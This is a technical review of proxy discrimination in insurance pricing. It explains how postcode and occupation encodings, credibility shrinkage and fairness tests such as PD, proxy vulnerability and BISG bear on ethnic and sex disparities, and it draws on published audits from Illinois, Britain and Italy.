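*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) describes an insurer that charges more for red cars. The insurer does not record how aggressively people drive, but aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more likely to have an accident than anyone else. The paper considers the surcharge unfair because a person's price would change if their race, and hence their choice of car, had been different.

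Suppose, for example, that there are two equally large racial groups, half of each drives aggressively, and aggressive drivers cost the insurer 600 while the others cost 400. Both groups then cost 500 on average. In group 0, 60% of aggressive drivers and 20% of the others have red cars. In group 1, the figures are 90% and 60%. A model that uses only colour charges 530 for red cars and 459 for the rest, so group 1 pays 513 on average and group 0 pays 487. The discrimination-free formula makes the gap slightly wider, at 515 and 486, because aggressive driving is an unrecorded cause of both car colour and claims. Using race as a rating factor would bring both averages back to 500, but that is direct discrimination.

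*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) attributes a narrower causal definition to the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz. Under this definition, proxy discrimination occurs when a variable predicts the outcome because the protected characteristic itself has a causal link to that outcome, perhaps through something the insurer can't measure. Race has no such link to accidents in the red-car example, so the surcharge wouldn't count as proxy discrimination, even though it overcharges one group.

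Postcode is hard to place in a causal diagram. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) lists zip code among the variables that the protected characteristic doesn't influence, and job information among those that it may. But ethnicity can influence where people live, for example through housing discrimination. If it does, postcode could be what *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) calls a redlining variable, after the practice of refusing services to minority neighbourhoods. The survey's criterion of "no proxy discrimination" requires that the outcome stay the same when such a variable is set to a different value. Applied to prices, this would rule out even the real difference of 100. Whether pricing by postcode counts as proxy discrimination therefore depends on which causal diagram the analyst draws, and claims data alone are rarely enough to show which diagram is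 right.

Another approach is to replace stand-ins with the causes they approximate. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) recounts the argument that women had cheaper car insurance claims because they drove less, which would make mileage the legitimate variable and sex a rough proxy for it. By the same reasoning, an insurer could record traffic and theft instead of postcode. This helps where the causes can be measured, but many can't be. Lindholm and colleagues give the examples of a driver's current health and state of mind.

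They give this as one reason for not basing their definition on causality. They also argue that inferring someone's group depends on statistical association, whatever its cause, and that many associations merely reflect which customers an insurer happens to have. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) adds that no major regulation explicitly requires insurers to prove that a risk factor is causal, and that the industry would probably resist such a requirement.

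Even a proven causal effect wouldn't satisfy everyone. If North has dangerous junctions because the authorities neglected its roads for decades, a causally justified surcharge makes North's residents, most of whom belong to group 1, pay for that neglect. An insurer could reply that it didn't build the roads and that a lower price wouldn't make them safer. Lindholm and colleagues state that their adjustment isn't meant to correct historical or current injustices.

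## How the choice of encoding affects fairness

A postcode can stand in for ethnicity only if the model can distinguish between postcodes, and the encoding affects how well it can. Encoding also affects how the model treats groups with little data. A few studies have measured such effects, but no published study appears to compare the fairness of encodings on an insurance pricing portfolio.

### Irreducible and reducible bias

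*Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) examines models that use the protected characteristic itself. It distinguishes two kinds of bias that encoding the characteristic can cause. Irreducible bias comes from real differences between groups. If one ethnic group has a higher average outcome than another, a model that uses ethnicity as an input will predict higher outcomes for that group, however much data it is trained on. Reducible bias comes from noise. A small group's average can be unusually high or low by chance, and this error shrinks with more data on the group.

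Their theoretical analysis covers a model that knows only a person's group and predicts "yes" if the group's rate is above one half. If the true rates for two groups are 0.55 and 0.45, the model predicts "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second, even when it knows both rates exactly.

Suppose the training data contain only nine people from the first group. The group's recorded rate will fall below one half 38% of the time, and the model will then predict "no" for both groups, so the noise makes their treatment more equal. If both true rates were 0.55, the same error would make their treatment less equal. Noise in small groups can therefore raise or lower measured unfairness.

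The cut-off at one half exaggerates both kinds of bias. An insurer that set prices in proportion to these rates would charge the first group 22% more than the second, and a small error in a rate would cause only a small error in the price. The distinction between the two kinds of bias also applies to pricing, but the effects would be smaller.

### Encoding ethnicity in the COMPAS data

The main experiment used data from COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely American criminal defendants are to reoffend. The models used 11 categorical variables to predict whether COMPAS had rated a defendant as medium or high risk. African-American defendants made up 44.4% of the data, while Asian and Native American defendants each made up less than 1%.

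Mougan and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network and gradient-boosted trees. They fitted each model without ethnicity, with one-hot columns for ethnicity and with target codes for it. They used three measures of fairness between groups. The first is the gap in the true positive rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies. The second compares the distribution of predictions, and the third compares the rates of both true and false positives. In this experiment, each measure adds up the gaps between a reference group and all the others, so a group with less than 1% of the data counts as much as the largest.

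Including ethnicity raised the AUC by about 0.1 but made the gaps up to ten times as large. One-hot encoding and target encoding without regularisation gave similar results. The results changed when Mougan and colleagues regularised the target codes, which they did in two ways.

The first was to add random noise to each person's code during training, but not when making predictions. In the logistic regression, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 removed most of the unfairness and lowered the AUC only slightly. More noise lowered the AUC further without making the model fairer. At the highest noise settings, the results often matched those of a model without ethnicity.

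Noise makes the code a less reliable guide to the outcome, so the model gives it less weight. In a linear regression with one variable, it multiplies the coefficient by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda^2}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the original codes and λ is that of the noise. If s is 0.15 and λ is 0.3, the model keeps a fifth of the ethnicity effect. The fairness gain therefore probably comes largely from using ethnicity less. An insurer that already leaves ethnicity out can't make the same gain.

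The second way was smoothing, which is the credibility formula with a weight that the modeller chooses. Mougan and colleagues tried weights of up to a million. Smoothing made the logistic regression and the neural network fairer but had almost no effect on the boosted trees. This is because trees use only the order of the codes, and smoothing never moves a group across the average. A logistic regression would need a very large coefficient to undo heavy smoothing, and a penalty on large coefficients discourages that. If an insurer uses boosted trees, smoothing the postcode codes may therefore not hide the differences between postcodes.

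As the regularisation noise increased, the AUC fell sharply for Asian and Native American defendants but only slightly for African-American defendants. The first two groups are so small that their results are uncertain.

A second test used FolkTables, a collection of American census data, to predict whether each of 60,729 Californians earned more than $50,000. Encoding race made a logistic regression substantially less fair but barely changed its accuracy, with an AUC of about 0.60 either way.

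Mougan and colleagues conclude that one-hot encoding consistently discriminates more than target encoding. Their results support this mainly when the target encoding is regularised. They varied regularisation only for target encoding, and a stronger penalty on the one-hot coefficients might have had a similar effect.

### Joining ethnicity and marital status

Modellers sometimes join two categorical variables into one to improve accuracy. Mougan and colleagues joined ethnicity and marital status, which produced 46 levels, such as "African-American, single". The table shows the logistic regression's largest gap in true positive rate between any group and the reference group.

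| Characteristic | Left out of the model | One-hot | Target codes, no regularisation | Target codes with noise | Target codes with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Marital status | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both joined | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Regularising the joined variable brought the gap back to 0.16, the same as leaving it out. This is still much larger than the gaps of 0.015 and 0.08 for the separate characteristics. Mougan and colleagues attribute the increase to the creation of the joined variable, but the models that left it out as an input had the same 0.16 gap, so the increase must come mostly from comparing 46 small groups instead of a few large ones.

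Part of it may be real, since a model can treat ethnic groups equally on average and still treat single people in one of them differently, but part may be chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that measures of the largest gap tend to overstate the true differences, especially when there are many small groups. For example, if a group's true positive rate is 0.7 and only ten of its members in the test data have the outcome, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.14, so a gap of 0.16 could easily arise by chance.

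Their solution is to measure the variance between groups and subtract the part due to chance, as actuaries do when they estimate the between-level variance for credibility weights. On another set of census data, an uncorrected measure indicated clear differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups. After the correction, the results were consistent with no differences.

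Insurers create similarly small groups when they combine occupation with region, and CatBoost makes such combinations automatically. Without this kind of correction, a fairness check on these groups will show large gaps even where none exist.

### Mixed encodings and reliance on particular variables

In *Encoding Matters*, Kopp, Maudet and colleagues (2025) studied how encoding changes the weight a model gives to each variable. They trained neural networks with five hidden neurons on 50 cases from each class. They used three synthetic datasets and five real ones on subjects such as income, criminal sentencing and heart disease.

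One-hot encoding was generally the most accurate, and integer codes in random order were generally the worst. There were two exceptions among the real datasets:

- Target encoding did better on the heart disease data, whose variables all have a natural order that one-hot encoding discards.
- On data about mushrooms, numbering the levels in order of their average outcome did about as well as one-hot encoding. Using the averages themselves did no better than random codes, because levels with the same average received the same code.

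This result differs from the benchmark by Pargent and colleagues, in which regularised target encoding was most accurate. Kopp and colleagues used far less training data, and the target codes they describe are averages without shrinkage.

The researchers measured how much a model relies on a variable by shuffling the variable's values and calculating the average change in the predictions. They then changed the encoding of some variables, kept the others as they were, and measured again. In one synthetic dataset, two variables have exactly the same relationship with the outcome, so any difference in how much the model relies on them must come from the encoding.

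In all the datasets, the encoding affected how much the network relied on a variable, though the effect was smaller in the real ones. One-hot encoding generally made a variable easiest for the network to use. This fits the COMPAS results, where one-hot encoding let the models make full use of ethnicity. Kopp and colleagues therefore recommend using the same encoding for every variable.

Pricing models usually combine variables encoded in different ways. An insurer might use age as a number, one-hot columns for vehicle use and target codes for postcode. If postcode and annual mileage contain some of the same information about risk, an encoding that makes postcode easier to use could shift the model's reliance from mileage to postcode. This could increase proxy discrimination with little change in accuracy. The recommended solution is hard to apply with 10,000 postcodes, but an insurer can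 run the same shuffling test whenever it changes an encoding.

The effect is probably weaker in a large portfolio than with 100 training cases, because with more data the encoding has less influence on which variable the model uses. Kopp and colleagues also measured reliance on variables rather than outcomes for protected groups, so they identified a way encoding could cause unfairness but didn't measure how much it causes.

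An earlier study, *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes, 2019), is closer to an insurer's situation because some of its models leave out the protected characteristic and encode only the other variables. It compared integer codes with one-hot encoding in decision trees and random forests. On census income data, with sex as the protected characteristic, the fairer encoding depended on the model and the fairness measure, and most differences were negligible. The comparison was also uneven, because the integer version of the data dropped records with missing values and the one-hot version kept them.

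The study's second dataset covers 1,000 German credit applicants, with age as the protected characteristic. The results section reports that one-hot encoding tended to be fairer, but the discussion reports the opposite. The study therefore offers little help in choosing between the two encodings, though its advice to test several on the data being used is reasonable.

### What is missing for insurance

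All three studies predict classes, such as high or low risk. An insurer's price can take any value and has to allow for exposure and for claims that are rare and vary in size. Most of the COMPAS results also concern models that use ethnicity directly, which insurers usually may not do. Those results don't show what happens when a model has to infer a protected characteristic from a postcode.

Research on fairness in insurance pricing has mostly compared ways of correcting prices. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) tests a fairness penalty on a large set of motor claims, and *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* compares several corrections in two types of predictive model. To measure the effect of encoding, a researcher would have to fit the same pricing model to the same portfolio with several encodings, then compare the resulting prices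 across protected groups. That comparison requires data on policyholders' ethnicity or another protected characteristic, and insurers often don't have it.

### Who pays for shrinkage

The effect of shrinkage on small communities can be calculated from the credibility formula. Suppose the average claim frequency is 0.10 and each community has 250 policy-years and a credibility weight Z of 0.5. A community with a true frequency of 0.06 then gets an estimate of 0.08 on average, and one with a true frequency of 0.14 gets 0.12. The first community pays 33% too much, while the second pays 14% too little.

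Without shrinkage, both estimates would be right on average, but they would vary more. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square error) under a Poisson distribution.

| True frequency | Average estimate without shrinkage | Typical error | Average estimate with shrinkage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.0155 | 0.08 | 0.0214 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
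| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.0237 | 0.12 | 0.0232 |

Shrinkage halves the error for the average community, barely changes it for the high-risk one and increases it for the low-risk one. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, give the general condition. Shrinkage reduces the expected squared error for a particular group only if

$$(\mu - V)^2 < \frac{1+Z}{1-Z}\,v$$

where μ is the average towards which the estimate moves, V is the group's true value and v is the variance of its raw rate due to chance. With Z at 0.5, the squared distance must be less than three times the variance. For the low-risk community, the squared distance is 0.0016 and three times the variance is only 0.00072. For the high-risk community, the limit is 0.00168, so it just meets the condition.

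Shrinkage still makes estimates more accurate for most communities. These numbers imply that true frequencies have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the communities at 0.06 and 0.14 are unusual. If the true frequencies are normally distributed, shrinkage increases the expected error for about 9% of communities, most of them low-risk. Across all communities, the typical error falls from 0.020 to 0.014.

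The two kinds of error raise different fairness concerns. Suppose 20 small communities have a true frequency of 0.06, and most of their residents belong to the same ethnic minority. Without shrinkage, some communities pay too much and others too little, but the errors largely cancel out across the 20. With shrinkage, they pay 33% too much on average. Together they have 5,000 policy-years, enough for a credibility weight of 0.95, but the model estimates each community separately. If their true frequency were 0.14, the same shrinkage would give them a discount of 14% at other customers' expense. Shrinkage can therefore favour or harm a minority. The effect depends on whether its members live in small communities and whether those communities have higher or lower risk than average.

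Removing shrinkage would bring back the extreme prices that a one-hot GLM gives to small postcodes. Holsbø (2018), in *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics*, describes how American institutions gave small schools massive funding because most of the best schools were small. Small schools were also over-represented among the worst, because their results varied more by chance. Similarly, people in small communities would be over-represented among both the most overcharged and most undercharged customers.

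Pooling data can also help minority groups when the groups are similar. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024) describes a simulation with one large group and two much smaller ones. A shared model almost always had a lower error for the two smaller groups than separate models did. The simulation was designed to show a benefit from pooling, so it doesn't indicate how often real groups are similar enough for pooling to help.

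Shrinking each community's estimate towards those of similar communities would reduce the systematic error, but the information an insurer uses to identify similar communities may reveal who lives there.

### What each encoding retains about group membership

The comparison below is reasoning from how the encodings work, not measurement.

The choice of encoding hardly affects proxy discrimination when every postcode has plenty of data and postcode enters the model as a simple factor. One-hot columns, target codes and random effects then give nearly the same estimate of each postcode's average cost, so the estimate reflects the postcode's ethnic mix to nearly the same extent under each method.

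The encodings differ when postcode interacts with other variables. Suppose two postcodes have the same claim frequency but different ethnic mixes. Target encoding gives both the same value, so the model can't separate them by postcode. One-hot encoding keeps them separate. If age affects claims differently in each ethnic group, a flexible model could then learn a different age effect for each postcode and so pick up some of the difference in ethnicity. Trees would need many splits to do this across thousands of one-hot columns. A neural network with embeddings could do it more easily, by giving similar vectors to postcodes with similar ethnic mixes. Embeddings therefore probably make it easiest for a model to infer group membership from claims data alone, although the penalty for rare levels limits this in small postcodes.

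The encodings also differ when a postcode has little data. Suppose people in group 1 cost £200 more than people in group 0 in every postcode, and group 1 makes up 45% of the portfolio. A postcode where group 1 makes up 80% then has an average cost £70 above the portfolio average, purely because of its group mix. The table shows how much of this £70 would enter the price under each encoding if the postcode had a credibility weight of 0.074, the earlier figure for 20 policy-years.

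| Encoding of postcode | Expected effect on the price |
|---|---|
| One-hot columns without a penalty | £70, with a large random error |
| Shrunken target codes or a random effect | About £5 |
| Smoothing between neighbours | Close to £70 if the neighbouring postcodes have a similar ethnic mix and plenty of data |
| Census-based vector | £70 if one of its coordinates tracks group 1's share |

Shrinkage reduces the proxy effect of postcode by the same proportion as it reduces real differences in risk. But proxy discrimination may not fall overall, because if occupation is also correlated with ethnicity, its coefficient can absorb part of the cost difference that postcode no longer explains. The age coefficient did this in the earlier example of young drivers in busy postcodes.

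A census-based encoding doesn't depend on a postcode's own claims. This makes it accurate for small areas but also an effective proxy for ethnicity, so it can apply the full £70 even where the insurer has never sold a policy. Leaving ethnicity out of the census data may not prevent this, because language, country of birth, household size and income can reveal much of the same information. But the same encoding could also give similar values to the 20 low-risk communities, so that the model stops overcharging them.

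Text-based encodings raise the same problem for occupations, because text encoders learn from general writing, which often associates particular jobs with men or women. The vectors for "midwife" and "nursery worker" may be similar partly for this reason, so a pricing model could apply what it learned about one female-dominated occupation to another with no claims history. Industry hierarchies raise the problem to a lesser extent, because they pull a small occupation's estimate towards its industry's average, which reflects the industry's mix of men and women.

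An insurer with data on a protected characteristic could test part of this reasoning by checking how well each set of codes predicts the characteristic, although this would measure only the potential for proxy discrimination.

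## Testing prices for proxy discrimination, and what tests have found

To measure proxy discrimination in a price, a tester needs to know each policyholder's group and how claims costs differ between groups. Few testers have both, so many of the best-known findings come from tests that can detect a price difference but not its cause.

### Predicting the protected characteristic

The simplest test is to fit a classification model that predicts each policyholder's group from the rating variables, in the form the insurer uses, and calculate its AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

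Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, tested for proxy discrimination in 172,559 European policies with eleven categorical rating variables. A logistic regression predicted the policyholder's sex with an AUC of 0.62 and was right 58% of the time. Women's claim frequency was 7.7% higher than that of otherwise similar men. Both conditions for proxying were therefore present, but neither figure measures its effect on prices, which was very small.

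They calculated these scores on the same data they used to fit the model. With thousands of postcodes, the classifier would overfit, so the tester would have to score it on policies that weren't used to fit it.

### Adding the characteristic and watching the coefficients

A second test fits the same regression twice, first without the protected characteristic A and then with it:

$$P = a + \phi W + \gamma^\top X + \varepsilon, \qquad P = a' + \phi' W + \kappa A + \gamma'^\top X + \varepsilon'$$

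P is the price or claims cost, W is the suspected proxy and X contains the accepted rating variables. If the coefficient on W changes when A enters the model, W was picking up part of the difference between the groups. In ordinary linear regression the change is exactly

$$\phi - \phi' = \kappa\,\delta$$

where δ is the coefficient on W in a regression that predicts A from W and X.

In the earlier example of nursery workers and roofers, men cost 100 more than women in both occupations, and the share of men is 80 percentage points higher among roofers. Adding sex to the model therefore lowers the roofer coefficient by 100 × 0.8 = 80, to zero.

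The result is harder to interpret when P is a quoted price and the tester lacks some of the insurer's rating variables. The coefficient on A then also includes any difference in risk between the groups that the missing variables would have explained.

The test suits a variable that enters the model as a single number, such as a target code. One-hot encoding 10,000 postcodes produces 10,000 coefficients to compare, most of them very noisy, and a boosted tree model has no postcode coefficient. Some newer measures avoid both problems by working with the prices themselves.

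### Distance from a price without proxying

Lindholm and colleagues measure how far a set of prices is from the nearest set that avoids proxy discrimination. Under their 2026 definition, such a price is a constant plus a weighted sum of the group-specific costs, with the same weights for everyone. The measure is

$$\mathrm{PD}(\pi) = \frac{\min_{c,\,v}\; E\Big[\big(\pi(X) - c - \sum_d v_d\,\mu(X,d)\big)^2\Big]}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi(X))}$$

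PD runs from 0, for no proxying, to 1. In the earlier two-postcode example, the unaware prices are 560 in North and 320 in South. Each group costs 100 more in North, so an allowed price can differ by at most 100 between the postcodes. The nearest allowed prices are 490 and 390. Each is 70 away from the unaware price, and each unaware price is 120 away from the average of the two, so PD is 70²/120² = 0.34.

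A companion measure, UF, is the share of the variance in prices explained by differences between the groups' average prices. In the example, UF is 0.49 for both the unaware and the discrimination-free prices, although the gap between the groups' averages falls from 170 to 71. UF doesn't change when all price differences shrink by the same proportion, so a tester should also report the gap in money.

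Lindholm and colleagues applied both measures to motor policies from a large multinational insurer, which recorded ethnicity to monitor who was buying insurance but didn't use it in pricing. The data cover 165,511 policy-years from around the turn of the century. Random codes replace the names of the five ethnic groups to protect confidentiality. Group 1 had 0.36 claims per policy-year, and the other four had between 0.23 and 0.26.

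| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, using ethnicity | 0.0892 | 0.0092 |
| Unaware | 0.0639 | 0.0028 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

A PD of 0.0028 means that prices typically differ from the nearest allowed price by about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. Proxying therefore accounted for little of the variation in prices. Most of the association between price and ethnicity remained in the discrimination-free prices.

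Some groups showed larger effects than the portfolio figure suggests. Proxying was strongest for drivers aged about 20 in group 1. UF was about 0.3 among drivers of that age and roughly 0.05 among those over 40.

To find the source, Lindholm and colleagues took the part of each price that no allowed price could reproduce and calculated how much of its variance each rating variable accounted for. The largest contributor was a variable whose name they had to conceal. One of its levels applied to 17.1% of group 1 but at most 1.8% of any other group. The variable has only five levels, so it isn't a postcode, though it could be a broad grouping of areas.

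This is the clearest published measurement of proxying by ethnicity in a real insurance portfolio. It can separate proxying from real differences in risk because it compares costs within each ethnic group, but it relies on a neural network's estimates of what each kind of policyholder would cost in every group. Those estimates would be mostly guesswork for small postcodes with few or no members of a group.

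### Premium differences for individual policyholders

Côté and colleagues measure proxying in money, using a "proxy vulnerability" equal to the unaware premium minus the aware premium. Their aware premium predicts cost while controlling for the sensitive variable, and corresponds to the discrimination-free price. A policyholder with a positive proxy vulnerability pays extra because of proxying. In the two-postcode example, the figure is 560 − 490 = +70 in North and 320 − 390 = −70 in South.

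They tested it on about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017, using claims for at-fault material damage and 16 rating variables, including territory. They chose credit score as the sensitive variable, partly because it correlates with race and income. About 40% of the sample had a high-risk score. If an insurer simply left the score out, most policyholders would get a modest discount, but a minority would pay 15% to 30% too much.

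The effect was so uneven that a portfolio average would make it look minor. Côté and colleagues therefore divide the portfolio into segments with similar proxy vulnerability, so that an actuary can see who pays the extra premium. The result measures proxying for credit score, not ethnicity. It assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the rating variables and the claims. It also assumes that the insurer charges the unaware premium, so judging the commercial price that customers pay requires a separate comparison.

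### Splitting a price change into direct and proxy effects

Abootalebi and colleagues ask what happens to the price when one characteristic of a policyholder changes. They define

$$\nu(x, x') = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x')$$

which combines the group-specific costs of profile x with the group mix of profile x′. When the two profiles are the same, this is the unaware price. For a move from South to North in the two-postcode example, the price starts at 320. Using North's costs with South's group mix gives 420, and using North's group mix as well gives 560. The direct effect is 100 and the proxy effect is 140.

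For a numerical variable such as age, the two effects are derivatives. With two groups, the proxy effect of variable i is

$$\mathrm{PE}_i(x) = \frac{\partial P(D=1 \mid x)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(\mu(x,1) - \mu(x,0)\big)$$

This is the rate at which the variable changes the probability of belonging to group 1, multiplied by the cost difference between the groups.

A price has no derivative with respect to occupation, because occupation is a category and can't change by a small amount. Abootalebi and colleagues solve this with multiple correspondence analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, which converts one-hot columns into uncorrelated numerical coordinates that summarise which categories tend to occur together. They kept all 65 coordinates, as many as there were non-redundant one-hot columns, so no information was lost and a GLM gave the same predictions as before.

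The method then adds up the direct and proxy derivatives along a straight line between the coordinates of the old and new profiles. The two totals sum exactly to the change in price. However, the points in between don't correspond to any possible policyholder, and with a nonlinear model a different set of coordinates could produce a different split. A variable with 3,000 postcodes would add 2,999 coordinates, and the method doesn't make the estimates for rare postcodes more reliable.

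In the European data, changing one category at a time for 1,000 policyholders had a median direct effect of 9.6% of the average predicted claim frequency. The median proxy effect was 0.24%, and the 95th percentile was 1.1%. One influential category was associated with fewer claims but was more common among women, who claimed more often, so its proxy effect partly offset its direct effect.

The other test used a public motor dataset in which women's expected claims cost was about 33% lower than that of otherwise similar men. The proxy effect of age was still small because age barely predicted sex. In artificial data where that link was ten times as strong, the proxy effect was about ten times as large. The results were therefore weak because the rating variables in these portfolios predicted sex poorly. Postcode could predict ethnicity much better.

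### Inferring ethnicity from names and addresses

All of these measures need data on the protected characteristic, and insurers seldom hold ethnicity. The law may restrict its collection, and customers may not want to provide it. In the United States, testers often infer it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG:

$$\Pr(\text{group} \mid \text{surname and area}) \;\propto\; \Pr(\text{group} \mid \text{surname}) \times \Pr(\text{area} \mid \text{group})$$

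For each racial or ethnic group, the tester multiplies the share of people with a person's surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's members who live in the person's area. The tester then scales the results so that they add up to one. A newer version, BIFSG, also uses the first name.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. In an area that is home to 0.02% of the Black population and 0.08% of the white population, someone with that surname has a 27% probability of being Black. In an area where those two percentages are reversed, the probability is 86%. Many testers then assign each person to the most likely group, so two people with the same surname can end up in different groups because of where they live.

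*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) checked BIFSG against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Of the voters it classed as Black, 74% were Black, but it classed about a third of Black voters as white.

They assigned each voter the average car insurance quote for a standard driver of the same age, sex and ZIP code. The table shows how many dollars higher each group's average monthly premium was than that of white voters.

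| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of misclassification alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The middle column shows the gaps between inferred groups when each voter's premium is replaced with the average for their true group. The gaps shrink because each inferred group includes voters from other true groups. The group classed as Black is 22% white, which lowers its average to $2.08 above the true white average. The group classed as white is 11% Black, which raises its average to $0.37 above the true white average, so the gap between the two inferred groups is $1.71.

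With actual premiums, however, inferred race overstated the gap for Black voters by 29%. The errors depend on the area, because BIFSG tends to assign people to the locally dominant group. For every 1,000 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number expected from the overall share, the error shifted by about 220 people towards counting voters as Black. The people classed as Black are therefore concentrated in heavily Black ZIP codes, where premiums are higher. After controlling for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

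This method is especially poor for auditing postcode prices, because the postcode helps determine both the price and the inferred group. The error can hide or inflate a disparity, and the tester can't tell which without some accurate data. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold demographic data and run the tests without showing the data to insurers.

The gaps in the table are differences in average quotes for the same standard driver, so they can arise only from where people live, their age and their sex. Without claims data, the gaps don't show whether the ZIP codes with higher premiums also have higher risk.

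### Quotes in American and British neighbourhoods

In *Minority neighborhoods pay higher car insurance premiums...*, a 2017 investigation, ProPublica and Consumer Reports tried to account for risk by comparing quotes with the average claims cost in each ZIP code. The insurance industry replied that these averages, which combine many insurers' claims, are an imperfect substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk.

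*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), by Fei Huang and Giles Hooker, reanalyses the Illinois part of the data. It covers quotes from 34 insurers in 923 ZIP codes, all for a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In the 104 ZIP codes where at least half of the residents were not white, the average annual premium was $482, which was 35% more than the $356 average elsewhere, while the average claims cost was only 12% higher.

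Huang and Hooker tested each insurer for conditional demographic parity, which requires equal average prices across groups after accounting for accepted risk factors. They regressed the logarithm of the premium on a minority indicator, the state's figure for claims cost and an indicator for Chicago. An insurer passed only if the whole 90% confidence interval lay within set limits, one of which was a gap of 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. This puts the burden of proof on the insurer, since it can't pass if a small sample makes the interval too wide.

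All 34 insurers failed the test. Premiums in minority ZIP codes were 9% to 43% higher than the two controls would predict, or about $34 to $158 a year. This result doesn't depend on the choice of standard-error formula.

The choice did reverse the outcome of the coefficient test. Huang and Hooker added the minority indicator to a model with claims cost and measured the change in the claims-cost coefficient. The usual formula for the standard error of that change treats the two regressions as independent and adds their variances. The correct formula subtracts their covariance:

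$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi - \hat\phi') = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi, \hat\phi')$$

Both regressions use the same quotes and nearly the same variables, so their errors are similar and mostly cancel in the difference. For one insurer, Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient changed by 12.5%. The standard error was 0.0245 under the usual formula and 0.0021 under the corrected one, which raised the test statistic from 1.34 to 15.73. Values above 1.645 counted as significant.

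None of the 34 insurers had a significant change with the usual formula, but all of them did with the correction. In 16 cases, the change also exceeded 10%, the minimum Huang and Hooker had set for a meaningful effect.

They attribute the error to pricing algorithms always returning the same quote for the same profile. But two regressions on the same noisy claims data would also be correlated, so the usual formula would be wrong there too. The corrected standard errors may also be too small, because they treat ZIP codes as independent, although insurers often price neighbouring ones together.

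The correction shows that the coefficient really changes, but this is weak evidence of proxying. The change equals κδ, so it must occur if minority ZIP codes have higher quotes after the controls and claims cost helps predict which ZIP codes are minority. Traffic or repair costs that the state's figure misses could produce the same result. The insurers also may not have used that figure, which Huang and Hooker tested because it was the only rating variable in the public data.

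The Illinois findings therefore show that prices differed between areas after limited controls, but they can't separate the effect of a ZIP code's risk from that of its residents' ethnicity. At a workshop covered in UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, Huang similarly stressed that the example illustrates the corrected method and doesn't support conclusions about any individual insurer.

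In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice reported a similar pattern in *Discriminatory pricing* (2022). Among people who sought its help with debt, people of colour paid about £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. In a mystery-shopping exercise, quotes were at least £280 higher on average in postcodes where most residents were people of colour than in mostly white ones. The Association of British Insurers replied that insurers do not use ethnicity to set prices.

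That reply addresses direct discrimination but not proxying. The £250 is a difference in average prices, which could partly reflect age or choice of car. The £280 is a difference between areas that Citizens Advice couldn't explain by crime, road accidents or deprivation, but it didn't have insurers' claims data, so it couldn't separate proxying from local risk.

### Birthplace and city in Italian car insurance

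An auditor who can request quotes can test for direct use of a characteristic without claims data by changing one answer at a time. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, submitted 7,680 profiles to an Italian comparison website in January 2024. The table compares pairs of profiles that differ in a single characteristic. A positive figure means the first profile was quoted a higher price. The last two columns use the average of the five cheapest quotes for each profile.

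| Difference between the two profiles | Cheapest quote, mean gap | Five cheapest, median gap | Five cheapest, mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Naples, not Milan | €92 | €113 | €128 |
| Born in China, not Milan | €118 | €128 | €200 |
| Born in Morocco, not Milan | €148 | €252 | €371 |
| Lives in Naples, not Milan | €367 | €278 | €657 |
| Looking for a job, not employed | €24 | €22 | €135 |
| No qualification, not a master's degree | €60 | €99 | €236 |
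| None (same profile submitted twice) | €7 | €0 | €10 |

In their results, Rondina and colleagues report a price gap between Milan and Naples of €128 by birthplace and €657 by residence. But in their discussion they write that residents of Milan pay €128 less than residents of Naples.

The birthplace gaps are evidence that insurers use birthplace directly. The two drivers in each pair have the same address, car, age and claims history, so postcode can't be acting as a proxy for birthplace. Quotes differed by more than €5 in every pair comparing a driver born in Morocco with one born in Milan, but in only 2% of pairs with identical profiles. Changing the driver's sex produced a median gap of zero. One company also offered quotes to fewer drivers born in Morocco, which a comparison of prices alone would not show.

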